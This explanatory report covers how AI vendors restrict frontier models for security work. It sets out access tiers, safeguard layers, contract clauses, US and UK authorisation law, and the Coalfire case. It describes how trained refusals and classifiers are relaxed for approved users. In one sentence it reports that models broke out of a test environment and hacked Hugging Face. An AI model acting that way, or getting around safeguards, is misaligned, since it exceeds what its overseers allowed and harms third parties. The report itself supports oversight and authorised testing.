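# Using restricted frontier AI models for security work: authorisation records, usage logs, limits of use and audit

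## What is a restricted AI model, and who counts as its deployer?

A restricted AI model is one that its developer makes available, either wholly or in its most permissive form, only to people and organisations the developer has approved. "Restricted" refers to who may use the model rather than what it will do, and approved users usually meet fewer refusals than the public does with an ordinary model. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both ran programmes of this kind focused on computer security.

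The models in this report are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They write text and code. When connected to software tools, they also work as agents, running a command, reading the result and then running the next command. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) reports that they can now do this for hours or even days.

Such a model is useful to anyone who looks for weaknesses in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its operator forbids, and an exploit is code or a series of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use skill, because defenders use it to repair software and attackers use it to break in. A vendor probably cannot leave this skill out of a model that programs well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of one model, Claude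 Mythos Preview, to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

### The two layers of safeguard

Vendors put two layers of safeguards on this ability. First, they train the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI gives credential theft as an example of a clearly malicious request. These refusals are part of the model, so they apply in whichever product a person uses to reach it. Second, vendors run classifiers, which are separate automated systems that screen traffic for signs of an attack and can block a request or flag it for review. Because classifiers are outside the model, a vendor can remove them for one customer only, without retraining the model.

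OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) shows that a model's outer guardrails are separate from the refusals it learns in training. It introduced a level of access called Daybreak Blue, which removed the guardrails from a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because they sometimes blocked legitimate defensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused the more sensitive prompts. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol declined this request with and without the guardrails, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, a sibling that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, answered it. Its predecessor GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI also reserved for approved users, had declined, so "trained to refuse less" is a matter of degree.

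### Why the same request can come from a defender or an attacker

Suppose that the maker of a web server announces a vulnerability in one version and issues a patch. A security team runs that version on forty machines and cannot restart them all tonight. The team does not know whether anyone could reach the flaw in its own configuration, behind its own firewall, so it asks a model to write code that triggers the flaw and runs the code against a copy of the server. This is called validating an exploit. If the code takes control of the copy, the team starts patching tonight. If the code fails, the patch may be able to wait for the weekend, although a failed exploit is only weak evidence of safety. After patching, the team runs the code again to check that the flaw is fixed.

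An attacker can read the same announcement as a defender, ask for the same code, and try it on someone else's unpatched server to see whether it works. The attacker's prompt and the model's output may match the defender's word for word. The two cases differ in who owns the server and whether the owner agreed to the test, and the model cannot verify either fact from the prompt. Either user can add a sentence saying that the test is authorised.

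In February, OpenAI gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which doesn't show whether the code really belongs to the user. A safeguard that judges only the text must therefore either block some honest work or let some attacks through. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists exploit validation and authorised penetration tests (simulated attacks that the system's owner has agreed to) as work that the standard safeguards may block. The access programmes try to solve this by checking, outside the conversation, who the user is and what work they do before relaxing any safeguards.

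### Three forms of restriction

A vendor may withhold every version of a model from the public, including versions with safeguards. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in this way and said that it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave the model to large technology and finance companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

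A vendor may also release a model to everyone with its safeguards on and relax them for approved users. Daybreak Blue works this way, and so does Anthropic's programme where it covers the public models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model's name therefore does not show which safeguards applied to a piece of work. In OpenAI's programme, approval alone does not change the safeguards. An administrator has to enable Daybreak, and in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user then has to turn on a switch that is off by default. One tester could send two requests to the same model within a minute and have them run under different safeguards.

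The rules for a given model also change quickly. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI applied its standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6 Astra. By 30 November, it allowed them reduced refusals on the model if their organisation was also approved for the higher level, Daybreak Red.

The remaining form is a separate model that the vendor has trained to refuse less and gives only to approved users. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as "purposely fine-tuned", meaning that the company trained a finished model further for security work. It made GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way, aiming to improve its skill at tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and to reduce refusals. In this form, the looser behaviour is in the model itself. The specialised model may not be the better tool for every job. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities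 and writing them up, which the company attributes to shorter and less detailed reports.

The way a model is restricted can also change. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 made the company's strongest model broadly available but blocked dual-use cyber work, while only a small group of organisations had Claude Mythos 5. Later in the year, Anthropic began offering Mythos models by application, with safeguards that depend on the level of approval.

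Calling this access "unmitigated" is usually inaccurate. OpenAI spoke of removing guardrails outright in the August version of Daybreak Blue, but the model's trained refusals stayed in place. OpenAI now states that Daybreak does not "remove all safeguards or all refusals". Anthropic warns its approved users that refusals and classifier blocks may still interrupt permitted work, and it prohibits some activities for everybody, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. Similar verified access exists for the life sciences, but approval for security work does not include it. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in force for every member of the cyber programme.

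The more exact term is "reduced-safeguard access", which means approved use of a model with some of its cyber safeguards relaxed. The other safeguards and the vendor's usage policy still apply. How far the vendor relaxes the cyber safeguards depends on the access tier. Each tier has its own permitted work, eligibility rules and security requirements.

### Vendor, deployer, target owner and auditor

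OpenAI and Anthropic write mostly of customers, organisations and users. This report uses narrower terms to distinguish who is responsible for what. The vendor is the company that develops the model and decides who may use it and with which safeguards. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model under its own authority and answers for that use. The target owner is the person or body with legal authority over the system under test. The auditor examines the records, independently of the testers, to check whether the work stayed within what the vendor and the target owner allowed.

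A deployer, in this sense, is normally an organisation, not the employee who uses the model. An independent researcher with individual access is both the deployer and the user. When a company hires outside testers, the testing firm is the deployer, since its staff direct the model, and the client is the target owner. This is consistent with Anthropic's rules, which say that a company that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply. When an in-house team tests its employer's own systems, the employer is both deployer and target owner, but different people often fill the two roles, because the testers' manager may have no authority over the department that runs the system.

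A vendor can also be a deployer of its own model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The company found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine, and reported them to Google.

Some customers receive the results of a restricted model without directing it. Since August 2026, Anthropic has run the scans in its Claude Security product on Claude Mythos 5. The customer selects some of its own code and receives a list of findings with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but it cannot prompt Mythos 5 for anything else. Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model. A Claude Security customer is a deployer only in a limited sense, because it is responsible for little beyond the code it submits and what it does with the findings. If a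 security company builds Mythos 5 into its own product, that company is the deployer, and the product's buyers are its customers.

### Approval from the vendor is not permission to test

A vendor's approval to use a model does not include permission to test other people's systems, because the vendor has no authority over them. It cannot consent to an attack on a hospital's network, for example. OpenAI says that Daybreak does not "authorize activity outside systems you own or are explicitly permitted to test". Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams (groups that imitate attackers to test defences) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance.

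A target owner may agree to a test while the vendor rejects the deployer's application. The test can then go ahead, but without the restricted model. OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. Having the vendor's approval but not the owner's permission is much worse, because the test itself is then unauthorised. It also breaks the vendor's terms. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy covers dual-use activity "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

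The model's output also does not count as consent. If a model produces a working exploit, the tester learns that no safeguard stopped the request, but not who owns the server.

### The access programmes in 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most cyber-capable model. It acknowledged that its restrictions had created friction for people doing honest security work and offered to reduce that friction for users who verified their identity. Teams that wanted even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

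Anthropic took a more closed approach at first. In March, it had accidentally published a draft that revealed its new model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...*). On 7 April, it announced Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to organisations it chose and committing up to $100 million in usage credits. In the same announcement, it promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals affected by the safeguards on its public models. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

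OpenAI added tiers to Trusted Access and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber with them. It began rolling out the next specialised model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). On 11 May it introduced Daybreak, a suite of security products, in a post that Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reproduces. Trusted Access became the part of Daybreak that governs who gets reduced safeguards. On 10 August OpenAI divided that access into Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, and Red, for advanced vulnerability research and simulated attacks, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red users.

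Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had opened with a single level of access. On 6 October the company replaced this with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and said that members of Project Glasswing would move to Specialized Access. OpenAI had started with a public model and an identity check, while Anthropic had started with a secret model and a short list of partners. By October both offered tiers of access that an organisation could apply for.

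The latest step in this sequence is OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on 5 November. Organisations approved for Daybreak Red still need separate approval to use it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that it went first to a limited number of Red customers, with stricter identity and account checks and more monitoring. OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions about which systems it should and should not touch, after its models broke out of a test environment that summer and hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and code. That training can help only if the deployer correctly states which systems the owner has agreed to have tested.

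## What do vendors require of organisations that get reduced safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort approved customers into tiers, and both ask for more proof and tighter security as the permitted work gets closer to a real attack. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts in some detail, but waits until the application to show applicants the programme's contract terms. OpenAI describes the evidence it accepts loosely, but its application form includes the text of its extra contract, the participant addendum.

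As of late 2026, Anthropic offers three tiers and OpenAI offers two, which the table lists in that order, with GPT-6 Cyber on its own row. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to identify the account it is working for.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly; stricter from 15 December 2026 |
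| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit and attack-tool development | Organisations | 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, highest-severity techniques | Organisations | 25 | As Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
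| Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and adult individuals | None stated | Identity or business verification |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | None stated | As Blue, plus enforced single sign-on |
| GPT-6 Cyber | As Daybreak Red | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | None stated | As Red, plus an IP allowlist for API access by default |

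### What an applicant has to prove

In Anthropic's programme, an owner or administrator submits one application for the organisation. It gives the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number, and describes what the security team does and how it will use Claude. Defense Access requires little beyond this information and the security attestations. An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days.

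Anthropic aims to process Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but was missing that target late in the year because of high demand. The evidence it requires depends on the type of applicant. An in-house red team must first show that its employer runs an established security programme. Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an outside body's finding that the organisation manages information security to an international standard) or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses controls over a period. It also accepts a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, if the scheme has run for at least a year. The applicant must then name the testing team and its lead, give its rough size, and confirm that each test is approved in advance. Professional certifications, published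 research or a redacted report of an internal test can serve as evidence of the team's skill.

A penetration-testing firm can qualify with only one item in its own name, such as accreditation from the testing body CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

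The published list does not require testing firms to confirm that the owner has approved each test, though it does require this of in-house and government red teams. This gap is odd because testing firms mostly work on other people's systems. Anthropic may address it in the terms it shows to firms that apply to serve clients.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no target date for these reviews. The applicant must show it has authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfers, and describe the work it cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

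OpenAI's process begins with a form that an enterprise administrator must approve and submit. As OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains, the identity-checking company Persona then emails the contact on the form to verify the business, and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It does not list a particular certificate or registration among these criteria, so applicants are less able to predict whether they will pass than they are at Anthropic.

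Approval for Blue does not include Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red and turns it on for the request. A team that only defends its own network may therefore have to apply for Red, the tier meant for simulated attacks, to get fewer refusals from the current models.

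The approval can be a short document. On 2 September 2026, when the programme still had a single level, a customer received Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The email gives the customer's account ID and a reference number, and it limits the change in safeguards to "the use cases you described in your submission". It does not repeat those use cases, name any users or give an end date, so anyone checking later what Anthropic approved would also need the application. Customers can download the application and the programme terms as a PDF. Nobody can edit an application after submitting it, so the PDF is good evidence of what the customer asked for. OpenAI's confirmation should be more specific, because the company tells customers to expect the approved models, the permitted users and the workspace or project to use.

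### What no tier permits

Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data, physical-world damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The owner of a target system cannot waive these bans. If a retailer asks its testers to flood its website with traffic until it fails, the test may be lawful, but the testers are not allowed to use Claude for it.

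The list is open-ended and differs from earlier documents. In the September email, Anthropic also kept its blocks on ransomware development, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an attacker uses to direct compromised computers. Red teams often build such servers to imitate an attacker. The October list does not mention these servers, and Red Team Access now covers adversary emulation and offensive tool development. Perhaps Anthropic now allows this work in the higher tiers, but a red team would be wise to get written confirmation before relying on that.

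### Security controls

Anthropic asks applicants to attest formally that their security controls are in place. Most are meant to stop an outsider from taking over an approved account. For Defense Access, staff must log in with a password and another proof of identity, and the organisation must replace its API keys at least every seven days so that a stolen key soon stops working. Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant login, for example with a hardware key that a fake login page cannot copy. The organisation must also control the testers' devices, restrict outbound network connections and carry out background checks.

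From 15 December 2026, Anthropic extends its requirement for phishing-resistant login to Defense Access and no longer allows static or long-lived API keys in that tier. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity with a short-lived credential from the organisation's own systems instead of a stored key. In the two higher tiers, applicants attest that they replace keys every week, but the setup instructions for Claude Console, the developer interface, require them to turn API keys off. A team on Claude Console should plan for the stricter rule and work without API keys.

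Anthropic can check some of these conditions itself. The Console shows whether a workspace meets the login and key requirements, and it counts users. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until the number comes down. Administrators count towards the limit even if they do no testing. In the higher tiers, only people on the team named in the application may join. Anthropic probably can't tell from its own systems whether a tester has passed a background check, so it relies on the customer's word for controls like that. It would be sensible for the customer to keep proof, although the published rules don't require this.

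OpenAI requires single sign-on in every organisation or workspace that uses Daybreak Red, so staff log in through their employer's central system and the employer can remove a tester's access there when they leave. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has listed, so someone who steals an API key can use it only from one of those addresses. Neither control prevents an approved tester from using the model against the wrong company's server.

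### OpenAI's participant addendum, clause by clause

The addendum extends the customer's main services agreement. The clauses below come from the version OpenAI used in August 2026, titled *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. The application form is now called *Request Daybreak Access*. OpenAI still requires applicants to answer accurately and to be willing to supply more information before and after they get access. It may also have revised the clauses, so a deployer should go by the copy it accepted.

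The answers on the form become part of the contract. In clause 1, the customer warrants that these answers are "true and correct in all respects". The signer makes a less strict personal promise that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry. The signer also confirms that they have the authority to sign and all the necessary internal approvals.

Clause 1 also requires notice of changes, but its wording is inconsistent. One sentence requires the customer to report "material changes". The next makes it a material breach, normally one serious enough to end a contract, to fail to report in writing a change to "any information" on the form. An organisation might think the departure of its named security contact too minor to report, but reporting it is safer because silence would be a breach under the second sentence.

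Clause 2 limits use to the customer's own personnel and to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". OpenAI calls these purposes the Approved Use Cases, and they include real-world security testing and vulnerability research. The clause does not list systems, so it cannot show that a particular test is authorised.

Clause 3 bans what OpenAI calls cyber abuse, which the August version defines mainly by technique, including credential theft, data exfiltration (copying data out of a system), social engineering and lateral movement (using one compromised machine to reach others). Red teams do many of these things with permission, so the clause exempts authorised testing if it does not enable real-world harm or target live systems without authorisation. By the end of November, OpenAI was using the shorter definition in its Cyber Abuse Policy, based on the compromise of a system's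 integrity, confidentiality or availability. That definition also covers work beyond the permission given, so it deals more directly with a tester who has permission for one server and carries on to the next.

Clause 4 covers credentials, which are the organisation's ID, its API keys and the individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer may give access only to personnel with a valid need for it. It may not share credentials with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent before it shares or sells the capabilities behind them. It is responsible for "all activities" under the credentials, which on a plain reading includes whatever an AI agent does with an approved key. The customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that somebody has misused the credentials. Misuse includes use for any purpose outside the Approved Use Cases, so the duty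 covers the customer's own staff as well as intruders. OpenAI sets no deadline in hours and does not describe what the notice should contain.

Under clause 5, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or business. It may suspend or end access without a refund, add conditions, or ask for more documents before letting the customer continue. Anthropic can similarly narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, the customer gets notice of a suspension only "as specified in the applicable program terms", which may not require any. A deployer with a fixed testing window should probably plan for losing access before testing ends.

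The sixth clause is the most expensive. It requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, which means defending it and covering what it owes, if a third party claims damages because somebody used the credentials in violation of the addendum. If a thief copied a tester's API key and used the model to break into a hospital, and the hospital sued OpenAI, the clause as written would make the customer pay, though a court might read it more narrowly. The indemnity applies to "any use" of the credentials that breaks the terms, whether or not the customer's staff were behind it.

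Service contracts often cap the amount that a customer can owe. OpenAI removes any such cap for the whole addendum, so the customer could apparently also face an uncapped claim over a false answer on the form. Only government bodies that are legally barred from accepting the indemnity are exempt from it. The duty to pay depends on whether a use violated the terms, so written permission from the target's owner could greatly help a deployer in a dispute.

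### Internal and external use

Under its standard services agreement, OpenAI allows customers to build its models into their own applications and offer those to end users. By default, both vendors limit customers with reduced safeguards to internal use, and they require separate approval for anything that serves outsiders.

For Anthropic, internal use means security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. It also includes bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure (reporting a flaw privately so that the product's maker can fix it first), if the researcher works independently and not for a client. A researcher who tests another company's website under that company's bounty rules is therefore doing internal work, while a consultant hired to test the same site is doing external work.

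A testing firm may qualify for Red Team Access because of its client work, but the tier covers only its internal work until Anthropic approves external use. Each service or product needs its own approval, which takes about a week. In the application, the firm names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. It must also accept a further contract, the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. A firm that serves customers without this approval breaks the programme terms, and Anthropic may remove it.

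Most testing firms would apply to run what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm's staff operate the model, review the results and give the customer a finished report, and the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A constrained product is software for defensive work with the model built in, and its customers can't prompt the model or see its raw output either. Anthropic approves constrained products only for Defense Access, and only if the vendor can retain the data. It does not yet accept any product that lets customers prompt the model.

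OpenAI defines internal use as "your own authorized team's work" and excludes security services sold to others. Its customers may still test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it. For example, a customer's security team could meet both rules by examining a supplier's software at the supplier's invitation. A paid penetration test for a client seems to belong in OpenAI's partner programme instead.

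OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* has two routes that closely resemble Anthropic's. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the results. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into a limited workflow that shows the customer selected outputs. Partners may use Blue or Red. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists IBM, KPMG, NCC Group and CrowdStrike among them. OpenAI says there that safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. This wording doesn't commit partners to any of these safeguards, so a client that wants a log of its test should ask for one in its own contract.

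Organisations can share their findings more freely than their access to a model. Anthropic at first restricted what Mythos users could pass on. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), the company began allowing them in May to share information about threats with others who might have similar vulnerabilities.

OpenAI sets narrower terms for government users. Its August addendum limits the government version of the programme to authorised defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. Users may not carry out offensive operations or phishing, or use the model to deploy or improve malware. Contractors can take part only in support of that work, so a defence company could not use this access to protect its ordinary office network. Anthropic,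 by contrast, admits government red teams to Red Team Access on nearly the same evidence as in-house ones, without asking for proof of a wider security programme.

### Terms added by a cloud provider

A deployer that reaches a model through a cloud provider may have to accept another contract. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 27 May 2026, applies to models that Google designates as "Advanced AI" and lets Google store and review prompts and outputs. The designation covers every version of Claude Mythos; OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models; and some ordinary Claude models when a customer uses them within the Cyber Verification Program. Accepting the addendum does not replace approval from Anthropic.

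Google asks organisations to accept its terms once per project, in its web console. The person who accepts declares that they have the authority to bind their organisation, but any user with a certain technical permission can accept. That permission comes with an administrator role, which an engineer may hold for other reasons. Google tells organisations how to withhold the permission. An organisation that runs several projects could easily lose track of who accepted what. A reseller that supplies the model must, for some customers, put equivalent duties in their contracts and give Google the right to enforce them directly.

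Google also restricts one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It classes the model as a "Google Frontier Model" under a different section of its terms, and the Advanced AI addendum does not cover it. Google's published abuse-monitoring rules for the model deal with logging and review, but contain no access tiers, evidence lists or user limits comparable to Anthropic's.

### What the terms leave open

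None of these published terms prescribes the form of an authorisation record. Anthropic comes closest by asking in-house and government red teams for confirmation of prior approval. It does not specify who can approve a test, what the approval must contain or how long the team must keep it. Teams provide the confirmation when they apply and do not have to send in each permission afterwards. OpenAI requires its customers to have explicit authorisation but does not specify its form either, so a signed ten-page agreement or a two-line email could satisfy either vendor's wording.

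The vendors and Google also do not tell customers to keep their own logs, though they write at length about the records that they themselves may hold. OpenAI does ask customers who report a technical problem for the request ID, the time and time zone, the model and the project. It uses these details for troubleshooting, but they would also be useful in a log. OpenAI also advises teams to name a reviewer and the person who will run a first workflow before they start. This is the closest thing in its guidance to a record of who was responsible.

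An audit right would normally let a vendor, or an auditor on its behalf, inspect a customer's records on stated conditions. Neither the programme terms that OpenAI and Google publish nor Anthropic's published rules include such a right, though the terms that Anthropic shows to applicants might. Under clause 5 of its terms, OpenAI can demand documents and cut off a customer that doesn't supply them. A deployer may therefore have to prove at short notice that a test was authorised, without having been told what evidence would be enough. The published terms don't entitle the target's owner to see what the model did on its systems, so the owner has to secure that right in its own agreement with the testers.

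## What permission does a security test need, and how should it be recorded?

Before a security test starts, someone with legal authority over the system has to give permission that covers what the testers will do. The vendors leave the form of the permission to the deployer, so its content has to come from computer-crime law and the testing industry's usual practices.

### Authorisation in US law

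The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. It covers at least every computer connected to the internet. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, and people who suffer damage or loss can also sue.

The leading case on exceeding access is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He logged in with his valid password, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. The majority held that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits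 to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his bad motive didn't make the search a crime under this Act. The majority pointed out that the government's reading would also make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who is allowed to park a car but takes it for a joyride.

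The majority called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats the question as still uncertain for terms of service and for letters demanding that someone stop.

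This test fits employees and customers better than penetration testers. A tester is paid to get through closed gates, so bypassing a password doesn't show that the tester did anything wrong. Only the owner's permission can settle that. The question left open in the footnote also matters. Suppose an owner permits a test of a web application but excludes one of its databases, and only the contract separates the two. A tester who reads the database has broken the contract and may also have committed a federal crime.

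Under *9-48.000*, the charging policy in the Department of Justice's manual for its attorneys, federal prosecutors don't charge access "without authorization" if the defendant had permission from "any person or entity with the authority to grant such authorization". They also don't charge it unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. To charge someone with exceeding authorised access, they normally need to show that code or configuration divided the computer into separate areas. A contract is enough only if it bans access to particular files, accounts or databases in all circumstances. A term such as "never open the card database" might therefore count, but "open it only during working hours" would not.

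The Department of Justice does not accept that a contract can automatically cancel a person's authorisation when they break a condition. If the owner expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear written notice that the person receives and understands, prosecutors treat any later access as unauthorised. An owner who wants to stop a test should therefore tell the testers in writing, and the testers should record when they received the notice.

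Since May 2022, the policy has also been that prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. When it announced the change, the Department of Justice warned that calling something research is "not a free pass", and gave the example of someone who looks for vulnerabilities to extort the owners of the devices.

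Deployers still need permission despite this policy, which guides federal prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. It doesn't stop the owner from suing or a state prosecutor from bringing charges. Both vendors' terms also require authorisation, so a researcher who probes a stranger's server in good faith might avoid prosecution and still lose access to the model.

### Consent in UK law

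British law addresses consent more directly. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 17 defines access as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from anyone who is. Consent therefore has to cover the specific kind of access. A company that lets testers log in to an application as ordinary users hasn't necessarily consented to their copying its database.

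A failed attempt at unauthorised access can be enough for a conviction if it sets off a security procedure, according to Mondaq's *Computer Misuse And Hacking Offences*, a solicitors' guide. The maximum sentence is two years and an unlimited fine. Mistyping a network address probably would not be an offence, because the tester would not know that the access was unauthorised. According to the guide, a person entitled to use a police database may also commit the offence by looking at a type of information they are not allowed to see. UK law may therefore give more weight than *Van Buren* does to written limits that are not technically enforced.

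Section 3A also makes it an offence to make, supply or obtain articles for use in computer misuse. An exploit that a model writes could presumably be such an article, depending on what the user intends to do with it. A signed permission dated before the exploit is good evidence that the tester intended to use it lawfully.

The government has promised to change the Act, mainly to protect researchers who have no explicit permission. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said he was looking at a "statutory defence" for people who find and share vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly quotes him as adding that they would have to "meet certain safeguards". His review was still going on in late February, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The day after that answer, an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed requiring ministers to review the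 need for a defence within a year, in a debate printed in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

The Record reported that the reform entered the government's legislative programme in May as part of a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which had lobbied for it, called this a turning point. But in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the proposals said the defence would be so narrow that most researchers would be no better off. The new defence had apparently not become law by 10 September 2026. The official text of the Act includes every change known to be in force by that date, and the only outstanding amendments it lists come from Acts of 2000 and 2003. The reform should make little difference to a deployer with the owner's consent, since its testers don't need the defence.

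### Rules of engagement

Testers normally record the permission and its conditions in a document called the rules of engagement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a widely used outline for this document in 2008, in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115). NIST defines the rules as constraints on the test that also authorise the team to carry out defined activities "without the need for additional permissions", so a tester who follows them shouldn't have to ask before each scan.

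NIST's template begins with the purpose, scope and risks of the test, then covers the people involved, the schedule, the test site and the testers' equipment. A communication section sets out whom the testers contact and what happens if there is an incident. The client lists the systems to test and those that are off-limits. The parties also agree which techniques the testers may use, how they will handle the data they find and what they will report, and both sides sign at the end.

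The *Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, a guide by practitioners, says testers should confirm that the network addresses on the client's list belong to the client, because one wrong digit can direct an attack at a stranger's systems. They should also find out whether a hosting company needs to be told about the test or asked for permission, and they need emergency contacts who answer at any hour.

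Neither document covers an AI agent that runs commands for hours. A deployer could reasonably add rules to the usual ones on whether the agent may work unattended, how fast it may send requests, and who can stop it. The owner should also know that the vendor may keep a copy of what the testers send. Anthropic requires data retention for members of its cyber programme unless they have an exemption, so it may store source code or passwords found in a test.

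### The Coalfire case

In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, two testers from the security company Coalfire, entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, shortly after midnight. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security, including that of some court buildings. When the alarm went off, the two men waited for the police, then showed the deputies a letter of authorisation with the telephone numbers of state court officials. The county sheriff then arrived and had both men arrested. He objected that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no power to let anyone break into it.

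The two men spent most of a day in jail. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and possession of burglary tools, later reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped them in January 2020. DeMercurio and Wynn sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The settlement did not resolve whether the state could have authorised the entry.

The main cause was the disputed authority of the people who signed. A genuine signature didn't help much, because the signatory's organisation used the building but didn't own it. The same problem can arise with computers, since a marketing department may run a website on the IT department's server, or a subsidiary may depend on its parent company's login system. If Coalfire had been required to record why the state could permit a break-in at a county building, someone might have contacted the county first.

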